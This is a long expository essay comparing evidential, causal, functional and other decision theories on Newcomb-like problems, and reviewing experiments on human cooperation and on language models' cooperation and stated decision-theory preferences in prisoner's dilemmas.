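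In Lewis's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets her million if and only if B leaves his thousand, and she can't influence what he does. In Newcomb's problem, she gets it if and only if a predictor forecasts that she will leave hers. Lewis connects the two problems in steps. The forecast need not come before her choice, as long as she can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a forecast, since it is enough that the million depends on a process that could be used to predict her choice. One such process is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in that situation, such as B.

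Even if B is a poor replica of A, the problem is still controversial. Suppose A thinks B will match her with probability α if she takes the thousand and β if she leaves it. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), leaving it is worth 1,000,000β and taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − α). Leaving it is better if the average of α and β exceeds 0.5005. With the payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 used earlier, the corresponding threshold was 5/7. Lewis concludes that Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed as too strange to matter, because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life. He takes the thousand in both problems, however alike the players are, but his argument works equally well for someone who leaves it in both.

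Some features don't carry over. In Lewis's table, taking the thousand adds the same amount whatever B does, as in Newcomb's problem, but with the earlier payoffs, defecting adds 2 if B cooperates and 1 if he defects. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, maintains that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. For superrationality, a more important difference is that B also has a decision to make. A and B reason about each other, and Hofstadter's argument depends on both reaching the same conclusion, whereas a predictor only needs to forecast well.

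### Turning the predictor into a player

Tohmé and Viglizzo define superrational types for symmetric games, so their definition doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, which has only one player. To apply it, we have to give the predictor payoffs, say 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. If we treat "take one box" and "forecast one box" as the same action, the diagonal consists of the two correct forecasts. You prefer the one that brings you $1,000,000 to the one that brings you $1,000, and the predictor is indifferent. Taking one box is therefore superrationally justifiable, although the game is still not symmetric.

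The superrational answer depends on the predictor's preferences. If the predictor most enjoys catching people taking both boxes, no diagonal outcome is best for both players. Fourny's elimination procedure, which does not require symmetry, behaves in the same way. Suppose the predictor has no ties and ranks both correct forecasts above both wrong ones. The procedure then ends with one box if the predictor prefers correctly forecasting one box, and otherwise eliminates every outcome. Sobel also considers predictors with preferences, and finds versions in which taking both boxes and forecasting this form an equilibrium, although both players would prefer one box correctly forecast. It is odd for the superrational answer to depend on the predictor's preferences, since in the usual story they don't matter to you.

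### Solving Newcomb's problem with numbers

The four decision theories apply without this change. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* uses a predictor who is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice you make. In the table below, p is your probability that the opaque box contains the million.

| Theory | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
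| Causal decision theory (CDT) | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 | Both |
| Non-Nashian Decision Theory (NNDT), if the forecast would certainly have been correct | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One box |
| Functional decision theory (FDT), if the predictor models your decision procedure with a 1 percent error rate | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

Under EDT, you take one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Accuracy here means the average of the predictor's success rates among people who take one box and among people who take both, not its overall success rate. Fusco (2023) recounts in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that when the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first encountered the problem, he thought a predictor could easily be right 90 percent of the time by forecasting that everyone would take both boxes, since nearly everyone would. Such a predictor is always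 right about people who take both and always wrong about people who take one, so its average is 50 percent and you should take both under EDT too.

Under CDT, if you become convinced you will take both boxes, you think the opaque box is less likely to be full and expect less money, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. Kment describes a related argument. If you knew what was in the opaque box, you would take both boxes whether it was full or empty, so it seems you should take both without knowing.

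The values for FDT depend on how the predictor works. If it forecasts from your star sign, the output of your decision procedure makes no difference to the forecast, so under FDT you should take both boxes even if such forecasts have an excellent record.

Supporters of taking one box often ask why people who take both end up poorer if taking both is rational. The usual causalist reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares instead judge a way of deciding by how well someone who uses it can expect to do. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises this standard using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Someone who sees the million can be certain of getting $1,000 more by taking both boxes, yet nearly everyone who leaves with a million takes only one. Both sides can agree on who ends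 up richer and still disagree about whether this shows that the choice was rational.

### Does the problem have a single answer?

Fourny points out that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem is compatible with both taking one box and taking two, because it doesn't specify whether the prediction depends on your choice. To make such a dependence easier to picture, he suggests imagining that you can't tell whether you are making the real choice or the predictor is simulating you.

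If you take that possibility literally, even a causal decision theorist may choose one box. Suppose you have probability s of being the simulation, and you care about how much money the real person gets. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in the box. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. Choosing one box is better when 1,000,000s exceeds 1,000(1 − s), or when s is above about 0.1 percent. But this reading changes the problem, because your choice may now cause the box to be full.

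Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the two answers belong to two different games. Let y be your choice and g the predictor's guess. Someone who takes one box reasons with

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y),

where the predictor fixes how reliably guesses match choices, and you fix the probability of each choice. Someone who takes both reasons with

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g),

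where the predictor fixes the probability of each guess, and you may choose any probabilities for y that are the same whatever the guess. Each game has one correct answer, but the two sets of assumptions conflict. For example, if you toss a fair coin that is independent of the guess, the predictor will be right half the time, so it can't also be right 99 percent of the time whichever way you choose. The assumptions can hold together only if you choose one option for certain, since a choice that never varies is independent of everything.

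Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's accuracy irrelevant because the conflict arises for any accuracy above one half. Accuracy still matters within the first game, where taking both boxes has the higher expected payoff if the accuracy is below 50.05 percent.

Wolpert and Benford also avoid any appeal to causation, and say that nothing changes if the predictor acts after you choose, or even watches you choose. Lewis allows a later prediction too, but only if you can't affect it, which is the condition causal decision theorists care about. They can accept that your choice and the prediction are correlated, because the predictor studied the causes of your choice, and still hold the prediction fixed when they consider a different choice. So they don't need to assume that choice and prediction are statistically independent, and showing that this assumption conflicts with an accurate predictor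 doesn't refute them.

### The smoking lesion

EDT, NNDT and FDT all favour one box, but they can disagree when a choice is evidence of something that doesn't involve a prediction. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that smoking is worth 1,000 to you, cancer is worth −1,000,000, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer but no one else does. If 80 percent of smokers and 20 percent of non-smokers have the lesion, smoking is worth −799,000 under EDT and abstaining is worth −200,000. Under EDT, you would therefore abstain, although abstaining does nothing to protect you from cancer. Under CDT, smoking is worth 1,000 more than abstaining, whatever the chance that you have the lesion.

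Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the agent who does best takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. FDT treats the cases differently because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure, whereas the lesion does not. NNDT should also recommend smoking, because the lesion is not a prediction that would have been different if the agent had chosen differently.

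Defenders of EDT can reply that the lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. If you can feel this desire, or "tickle", you already have the evidence that your choice would otherwise provide. Suppose 80 percent of people with the desire have the lesion, whether or not they smoke. Once you notice the desire, smoking is worth −799,000 and abstaining is worth −800,000, so you should smoke under EDT as well. According to *New paper* (2017), an announcement from MIRI, the research institute behind FDT, one can modify EDT to recommend smoking.

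*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports Arif Ahmed's objection to treating this as a defence of EDT. He argues that if you can detect the tickle, you are not in a genuine smoking lesion problem, so your choice is little evidence about which theory is right. The paper also describes how the lesion could instead influence which decision theory you use. Knowing your desires wouldn't reveal this influence, though knowing which theory you follow might.

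The tickle reply can also remove EDT's case for taking one box. Suppose the predictor relies only on an inclination that you can feel, and you know that people with your inclination find the million 90 percent of the time, whatever they choose. The expected value is then $900,000 for taking one box and $901,000 for taking both. EDT favors one box only if the forecast tracks something you don't already know about yourself, such as the conclusion your reasoning will reach. The same applies to Spohn's prisoners, whose shared history makes them think alike. If A already knows how that history has shaped her, she learns more about B from her own choice only if it reveals something else they share.

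### Betting on the past

Ahmed devised a different case that depends on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on a proposition P. She accepts one by raising her hand and the other by lowering it. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

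| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Suzie raises her hand** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Suzie lowers her hand** | +$1 | −$10 |

Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. Lowering it is therefore sure to win $1, and raising it is sure to lose $1. Under EDT, she lowers it. Under CDT, she uses the same probability q that P is true for both acts, because P is about the distant past, which she can't affect. Raising her hand is then worth 11q − 1 and lowering it is worth 11q − 10. Raising it is $9 better whatever q is, so under CDT she raises it, although she is certain to lose $1 by doing so.

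Suzie's payoffs have the same order as those in a prisoner's dilemma, with the past in place of the other player. *Causal Decision Theory is false* considers the objection that her case is therefore just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. It replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even then, but everyone who heard about Suzie's bets thought she should lower her hand. Believing in determinism is also less eccentric than believing in a supernatural predictor.

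Another objection is that Suzie should ignore the two of the four outcomes that determinism excludes. But ignoring them means abandoning CDT's usual method, which holds the past fixed and supposes a small miracle. Under that method, raising her hand could pay $10 only in a world where the laws of nature had failed, and she is certain that they will not fail.

A causal decision theorist could instead hold the laws fixed and suppose that the past had been different. P would then match whatever Suzie did, so she should lower her hand. But Kment shows that the same problem arises if the bet is on whether the laws, combined with the past state that *actually* obtained, determine that she lowers her hand. With the laws held fixed, the truth of this proposition doesn't vary with her choice, so the theory again favors raising her hand, although doing so is sure to lose.

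Kment's own solution keeps fixed every fact that your decision can't causally affect, and evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. The value of an act A is

w · (A's value under EDT if those facts determine your act) + (1 − w) · (A's value under CDT if they do not),

where w is the probability that the facts determine your act, given that they leave A possible. Suzie is certain of determinism, so w is 1 and she lowers her hand.

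Kment's theory does not always recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to take both. Under the theory, a person should take one box if she is certain that facts beyond her influence determine her choice, and both if she is certain that they do not. Even slight uncertainty can change the recommendation. Suppose the predictor is 99 percent accurate in either case and w is the same for both acts. The EDT part favours one box by $979,000 and the CDT part favours both by $1,000, so one box is better once w exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1 percent. The theory also appears to require a convinced determinist to abstain in the smoking lesion problem if she can't detect the lesion's influence on her.

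Fusco defends CDT against a related argument by Adam Elga, which compares a bet on the truth of a deterministic theory you firmly believe with a Newcomb problem. In the Newcomb problem, the million depends on what that theory, applied to the past, predicts you will do. Elga thinks you should raise your hand to bet on the theory, but that a causal decision theorist should keep it down in the Newcomb problem. He proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices if you treat the combinations that the theory rules out as impossible even when supposing an act.

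Fusco replies that the probabilities need not stay the same. As you deliberate about the bet, you become more confident that you will raise your hand, and therefore that the past leads to your raising it. In the Newcomb problem, your confidence can fall instead. So even if you begin both problems with the same beliefs, you may have different beliefs by the time you choose.

This answers Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Suzie's original bet. Deliberation can change q, but raising her hand is still $9 better under CDT at every value of q. Fusco also reports Joyce's more direct reply that if determinism is true, one of your options is impossible, so you aren't facing a decision, and CDT needs to apply only if determinism is false. This reply leaves Suzie without advice. *Causal Decision Theory is false* already objects that a decision theory should cover the choices people actually face,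 and gives a version of the bets in which the laws only make outcomes probable. In that version, the act favoured under CDT loses 20 cents on average, while the other gains 20 cents.

NNDT and FDT both seem to favour Suzie lowering her hand. If P works like a prediction that would still have been correct had she acted otherwise, she compares a gain of $1 with a loss of $1, as under EDT. Under FDT, the past settles which procedure she runs and on what input, but the procedure's output settles whether such a past leads to a lowered hand. On this reading, P depends on the output. However, Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the graph, so the verdict is less secure than the one on Newcomb's problem.

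### Paying after losing a coin toss

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a coin. As described on the discussion website LessWrong, Omega asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

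Before the toss, someone who would pay can expect 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and someone who would refuse can expect nothing. But after the coin lands tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both CDT and EDT lead to refusal. Under EDT, paying would be excellent evidence that Omega would have rewarded you after heads, but you know that the coin did not land heads. NNDT leads to refusal for a similar reason. If you had refused, Omega would have predicted it, but the coin would still have landed tails.

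Under updateless decision theory, you pay, because you choose the policy that was best before you learned how the coin landed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of this theory. Whether you pay under FDT depends on which probabilities you use. If you have ruled out heads, fixing your procedure's output at "pay" is worth −$100. If you use the probabilities from before the toss, it is worth $4,950, because Omega's prediction in the heads case depends on the same output.

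Choosing whether to pay Omega resembles the choice of a player in the Platonia dilemma whose die tells her not to send a telegram. She has a reason to obey the die, since if she ignored it, the others would ignore theirs too. You have no such reason to pay after Omega's coin lands tails, because the only person who would gain is you in a case that did not occur. The argument for paying therefore depends on valuing your gain in that case directly. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky suggested that most people would agree to pay if Omega regularly made such requests, but then paying could also bring real rewards later.

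### Verdicts compared

In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict obtained by applying an account's definition to the case. The other verdicts come from works already discussed. The smoking lesion column assumes that you can't detect the lesion's influence on you, and the past bet column assumes certainty about determinism.

| Account | Exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Suzie's bet on the past | Counterfactual mugging |
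|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Cooperate | One box if accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent | Abstain | Lower hand | Refuse |
| CDT | Defect | Both boxes | Smoke | Raise hand | Refuse |
| NNDT | Cooperate | One box | Smoke* | Lower hand* | Refuse* |
| FDT | Cooperate | One box | Smoke | Lower hand* | Pay, using probabilities from before the toss* |
| Kment's theory | Cooperate if certain of determinism* | One box if certain that unaffected facts determine the choice; both if certain they do not | Abstain if certain of determinism* | Lower hand | Refuse* |
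| Superrational types | Cooperate | None, unless the predictor is a player; then one box if the predictor has no contrary preference* | None* | None* | None* |

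## Do people and AI systems reason in these ways?

Many people cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, even with anonymous strangers, but we can't tell how they reason from their choices alone. Six of Hofstadter's twenty friends cooperated, for example, but not because of his argument. Researchers have therefore studied how cooperation changes with the payoffs and with what the players know about each other. They can also read the reasoning that an AI system writes out before it chooses.

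### People who expect their intentions to show

Capraro and Halpern use translucent players to explain how people behave in experiments. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks that each of the others will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switched to defecting, each of them would independently notice with probability α and then defect too.

In a typical experiment, people choose anonymously at computers, so nobody could notice a player switching strategies. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where a guilty face can give them away. They accept that these beliefs are arguably inappropriate in the laboratory. If they are right, people who cooperate there are responding sensibly to a false belief that others might detect a switch.

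Experimenters often describe cooperating as paying a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit g. A player who cooperates expects βg − c, and one who switches to defecting expects (1 − α)βg. Cooperating is therefore rational when

αβg ≥ c.

If α and β are both 1/2, for example, the benefit has to be at least four times the cost. If people differ widely in α and β, more of them should cooperate as the benefit rises or the cost falls. Experiments show the same pattern. In one study where the benefit was ten times the cost, close to 80 percent cooperated.

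Capraro and Halpern apply the same beliefs to three other games in which everyone does better by cooperating than in the only Nash equilibrium.

| Game | What cooperating means | What experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | Contributing all one's money to a shared pool | More cooperation when contributions earn more and when the group is larger |
| Bertrand competition | Charging the highest allowed price | Less cooperation with more firms or a higher minimum price |
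| Traveler's Dilemma | Claiming the highest allowed amount | Less cooperation when the reward for a lower claim is larger |

In the public goods game, each of N players has a dollar, and every dollar contributed pays ρ dollars to each player, where ρ is less than 1. Contributing therefore costs a player 1 − ρ after her own return. If she kept her dollar, she would expect αβ(N − 1) of the others to notice and withdraw theirs, and she would lose ρ for each dollar withdrawn. So contributing is rational when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. This condition is easier to satisfy in a larger group because more people might react.

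In Bertrand competition, the firm with the lowest price makes all the sales, and firms that tie for the lowest price share them. A firm that cooperates by charging the highest price earns something only if every other firm does the same, which has probability βᴺ⁻¹ with N firms. If β is 1/2 and the minimum price is 2 percent of the maximum, cooperating is irrational with seven or more firms.

In their proof for this game, Capraro and Halpern overlook the temptation to undercut by a dollar. With two firms and a maximum price of $100, a firm that charges $99 wins the whole market unless its rival notices, so cooperating also requires α to be about 1/2 or more. With four firms, the threshold is only about 0.37, because more rivals might notice. For small numbers of firms, the model can therefore predict *more* cooperation as firms are added, contrary to the experimental results.

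In the Traveler's Dilemma, an airline has damaged two identical suitcases. Each owner claims an amount between L and H, and both receive the lower of the two claims. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus and the other pays a penalty of the same size. Claiming H is better than claiming L if the bonus is at most (H − L)β/(1 − αβ). When α is below 1/2, a player must also resist claiming a dollar less than H, which requires the bonus to be at most

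[1 + α(H − L − 1)] / (1 − 2α).

Capraro and Halpern give (H − L − 1)/(1 − 2α) for this second limit, but it doesn't follow from their stated payoffs. If claims run from $2 to $100, α is 0.1 and β is 1/2, the bonus can be at most about $13, whereas their formula would allow about $52. Either way, a larger bonus makes cooperating harder to justify, as the experiments suggest.

### Other explanations of the same choices

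Several rival theories fail to explain at least one of these patterns. In quantal response equilibrium, players usually choose the better action but sometimes err. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, so this theory can't explain cooperation rates above 50 percent. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's theory, in which people dislike unequal payoffs, makes no clear prediction about the effect of group size in the public goods game.

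Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's theory assumes that people care about their own payoff, the total payoff and the payoff of whoever gets least. Capraro and Halpern acknowledge that this theory predicts all the patterns in their list, so we can't tell from those patterns whether people cooperate because of what they believe or what they want.

An experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky helps to separate the two explanations. About 37 percent of people cooperated when they didn't know the other player's choice, but only about 10 percent did when they knew it. If people cared only about the payoffs, including the other player's, anyone who would defect after learning the choice, whatever it was, should also defect without knowing it. Translucency can explain the difference, because a player who already knows the other's choice has no reason to worry that her own will leak.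 But evidential decision theory (EDT) explains it equally well, because once a player knows what the other did, her own choice is no longer evidence about it.

Shafir and Tversky called the underlying habit "quasi-magical thinking". People act as if their own thinking influenced the other player's, although they know that it doesn't. Capraro and Halpern say their model can be read as a formal version of this idea.

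Capraro and Halpern also try to separate their account from Charness and Rabin's with a game in which one person decides who gains a sum of money and who loses the same sum. The payoffs add up to zero either way, and the worse-off person loses the same amount, so Charness and Rabin's theory predicts that people will take the money. A quarter of them gave it away. Capraro and Halpern suggest that these people imagined their social circle finding out and approving, but this adds a motive that is not part of the condition αβg ≥ c. Measuring α would test their account more directly, and they say this has yet to be done.

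### Telling language models how alike they are

Language models can fit Hofstadter's description better than people do, since two agents may run the same model. But Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, without intervention, recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde reports an average of 0.072 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

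Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether information about similarity changes how models play the prisoner's dilemma. They gave nine models a version with 2 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. They told each model to maximize its own points and said that the other agent's way of reasoning and reaching conclusions was X percent similar to its own. The other agent would see the same information. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, with ten samples at each step.

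| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From none at 0 percent to full cooperation at 100 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent when the score is 80 percent, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

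The six models in the top row reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. The exact rates are rough because each step had ten samples, but the differences between models are far too large to be due to chance.

Kundu and colleagues also used another model to sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was common everywhere, and concern for the total payoff was mostly absent. Arguments from the symmetry between the players became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases. So these models seem to have cooperated for roughly Hofstadter's reason rather than out of generosity. But written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because it may omit things that affected the choice.

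At 100 percent similarity, one Claude sample defected, arguing that both players would see that defecting is dominant and so both would defect. GPT 5.4 mini reasoned the same way. As Spohn noted, players who both defect are also acting alike. At 80 percent, another Claude sample treated the similarity score as the chance that the players' choices would match. It valued cooperating at 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and defecting at 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4, so it cooperated.

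Some of the models' behaviour depended on wording. When Kundu and colleagues described the players as 30 percent "different" instead of 70 percent "similar", and changed the other scores to match, Gemini's choices stayed much the same. Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude always defected. The two descriptions contain the same information, so under any theory of rational choice they should lead to the same decision.

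In Chicken, Gemma went straight every time when the similarity score was 0 percent. One rationale in the models' reasoning was that a completely different player wouldn't choose the same action. But a dissimilar player won't necessarily choose the opposite action, because the two choices might be unrelated.

### Scores that carry no information

In a further experiment, Kundu and colleagues told the models where the similarity score came from. Some scores supposedly came from tests of moral judgement, personality or decision theory. Others came from comparing random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to the two agents, so a match was not evidence of how either agent thinks.

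Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the random score was higher. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise, but they still cooperated in about 25 and 67 percent of cases, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Three models also cooperated in the basic game when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Hofstadter's argument depends on having a reason to think that the players reason alike, but the word "similar" was sometimes enough to get these models to cooperate.

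The models also overestimated how similar they were to each other. Kundu and colleagues compared five of them on expert-level academic questions and found little agreement in their answers, but when each model read another's answers and reasoning and rated their similarity, it usually gave a high score. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models averaged 1.02 when given scores based on actual agreement, almost the payoff of mutual defection, and 1.62 when given their own ratings. The exaggerated scores made them better off on average, but a model that cooperates because of such a score can lose to one that ignores it.

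Other researchers have given models better evidence that their partners resemble them. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that agents that plan ahead reach stable cooperation consistently in simple social dilemmas. These agents see records of earlier play and can infer from them whether a partner behaves as they do. Meulemans and colleagues model them as "embedded Bayesian agents", which treat their own decisions as evidence about similar partners.

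Whether the partner is the same model also seems to have little effect on cooperation. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This is consistent with Hofstadter's account, which requires only that the players reason alike.

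### An equilibrium for partly similar players

Kundu and colleagues propose a solution concept to describe the models' behaviour. Suppose that everyone in a symmetric game uses the same strategy s, and a player considers switching to s′. She thinks each other player would make the same switch with probability b and would otherwise keep to s. With two players, s is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if, for every alternative s′,

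u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, (1 − b)s + bs′),

where u gives a player's payoff from her own strategy, listed first, and the other player's. At b = 0, nobody else would switch, and the condition is the one for Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, everybody would, and the equilibrium is the superrational profile in mixed strategies.

Suppose both players defect under the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. If A instead cooperates with a small probability ε, she loses 1 each time, for an expected loss of ε. B would make the same change with probability b, and his cooperation is worth 4 to her, so her expected gain is 4bε. The chance that both end up cooperating is small enough to ignore. Defection is therefore stable as long as b is at most 1/4.

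Now suppose both cooperate. A small chance of defecting gains A 2ε from her own defections and costs her 3bε from B's, so cooperation is stable once b is at least 2/3. For values in between, let x be the probability with which both players cooperate. If A raises her own probability slightly, her payoff changes at the rate

4b − 1 − (1 + b)x.

At equilibrium this rate is zero, so x = (4b − 1)/(1 + b). For example, when b is 1/2, both players cooperate with probability 2/3.

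Allowing small changes in A's strategy affects when cooperation is stable. If A could only switch completely to defecting, she would compare 3 from mutual cooperation with 5(1 − b) + b = 5 − 4b from defecting, and cooperation would be stable when b is at least 1/2. But at b = 0.6, she gains by defecting occasionally, even though she would lose by defecting for certain.

The number b differs from the probability that the players' choices match. For example, if both intend to cooperate and b is 0.7, A is certain that B will match her if she cooperates, but expects him to match her with probability 0.7 if she defects. The simple model of evidence used one matching probability for both actions, which is why its threshold was 5/7 rather than 2/3. The two numbers also differ when players randomize. When b is 1/2 and both players cooperate with probability 2/3, they draw their actions independently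 and match 5/9 of the time.

Some games have no b-similarity equilibrium unless b is 0 or 1. Kundu and colleagues give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. If both players choose the same action for certain, each gets 1 but could expect 2 − b by switching to the action that beats it. If they randomize, each expects less than 1. At least one action in A's mix does at least as well as her average against B's current strategy. She would get 1 from that action if B switched to it too, so she gains by playing it for certain.

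### How well does the equilibrium fit the models?

In the experiments' main payoff table, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. This removes the range in which players should mix cooperation and defection, so they are predicted to switch abruptly from defecting to cooperating at b = 1/2. Gemini switched at 50 percent when Kundu and colleagues gave it more time to reason. When they raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 and kept the gain from defecting at 1, the predicted switch moved to 20 or 10 percent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once scores reached 10 to 30 percent.

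These results support the view that the models weigh payoffs against the chance of a shared decision, but they don't show that the models use b-similarity specifically. In several examples, a model assumed that the other player would copy it with some probability and would otherwise defect. That assumption and b-similarity predict the same switching point in the experiments' payoff tables. Their predictions would differ with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. A player who expects either a copy of her own strategy or a certain defector should then cooperate fully once the probability of a copy reaches 1/2, while under b-similarity the threshold is 2/3.

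Results from the public goods game fit the theory less well. With three players and the payoffs that Kundu and colleagues used, players in equilibrium should again switch to cooperating at 50 percent similarity. Only Gemini cooperated at high rates from 60 percent upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 percent of the time, and Claude never cooperated. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity, the chance that both other players contribute is only 25 percent. But payoffs in this game rise by the same amount with each contributor, so a player who maximizes her expected payoff needs to consider only the average number of others who would contribute.

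Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 had little effect on these models, as one would expect of players who maximize expected payoffs. *More at Stake* (2026) finds that scale does matter in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. When no payoff exceeds 1, all five models tested cooperate more if told to act selfishly than if told to act cooperatively. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperate more if told to act cooperatively. Changing the scale does not change the game, so such experiments partly measure how a model responds to the particular numbers used.

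### Asking models which theory they accept

Researchers have also asked models about decision theory directly. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues compiled a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, including 130 that test whether a model's answers agree with EDT, causal decision theory (CDT), both or neither. They found that more capable models tended to favour EDT, and Kundu and colleagues report that Anthropic found the same trend when evaluating its model Claude Opus 4.7.

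Scores on these questions need careful interpretation because, as Emery Cooper, who helped compile the questions, notes, some answers depend on more than the model's decision theory. One question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will produce an agent that follows CDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, although someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. Most of the clearer questions on which Opus departed from EDT also do not distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT), because both recommend the same answer.

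*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two of the newest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. The paper's main experiment shows how easily training can change such views.

The researchers had Kimi K2.6 play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, in which a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the copy 2. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose k of the 16 responses cooperate. A cooperator scores 2(k − 1)/15 − 1 and a defector scores 2k/15, which is about 1.13 more. The training therefore reinforces defection in every mixed group, even though responses score higher when all cooperate than when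 all defect. It compares responses while holding the rest of the group fixed, as CDT compares actions while holding the other player's choice fixed.

Kimi learned to defect, and its stated opinions changed too. It became 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct theory. On the 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. It said that cooperating with a twin is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 afterwards. The researchers stress that the setting was highly simplified and that ordinary training might have a much weaker effect.

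Nobody gave Kimi a new argument for CDT, so its change of opinion is not evidence that CDT is right. The same caution applies to models that favour EDT or FDT, because they learn from human writing that includes arguments for those theories. Agreement among models may reflect similar training, just as agreement among Hofstadter's friends might have reflected similar schooling.

Behaviour can still show that a player's beliefs are wrong. If Gemini cooperates because a prompt describes GPT 5.4 mini as 100 percent similar to it, GPT defects and Gemini gets nothing. That the prompt misled Gemini can be consistent with every theory, but the theories differ about a case where the description is true. Watching two real copies doesn't settle that difference, because the experiment records only what both copies did and not what either should have expected from a different choice.
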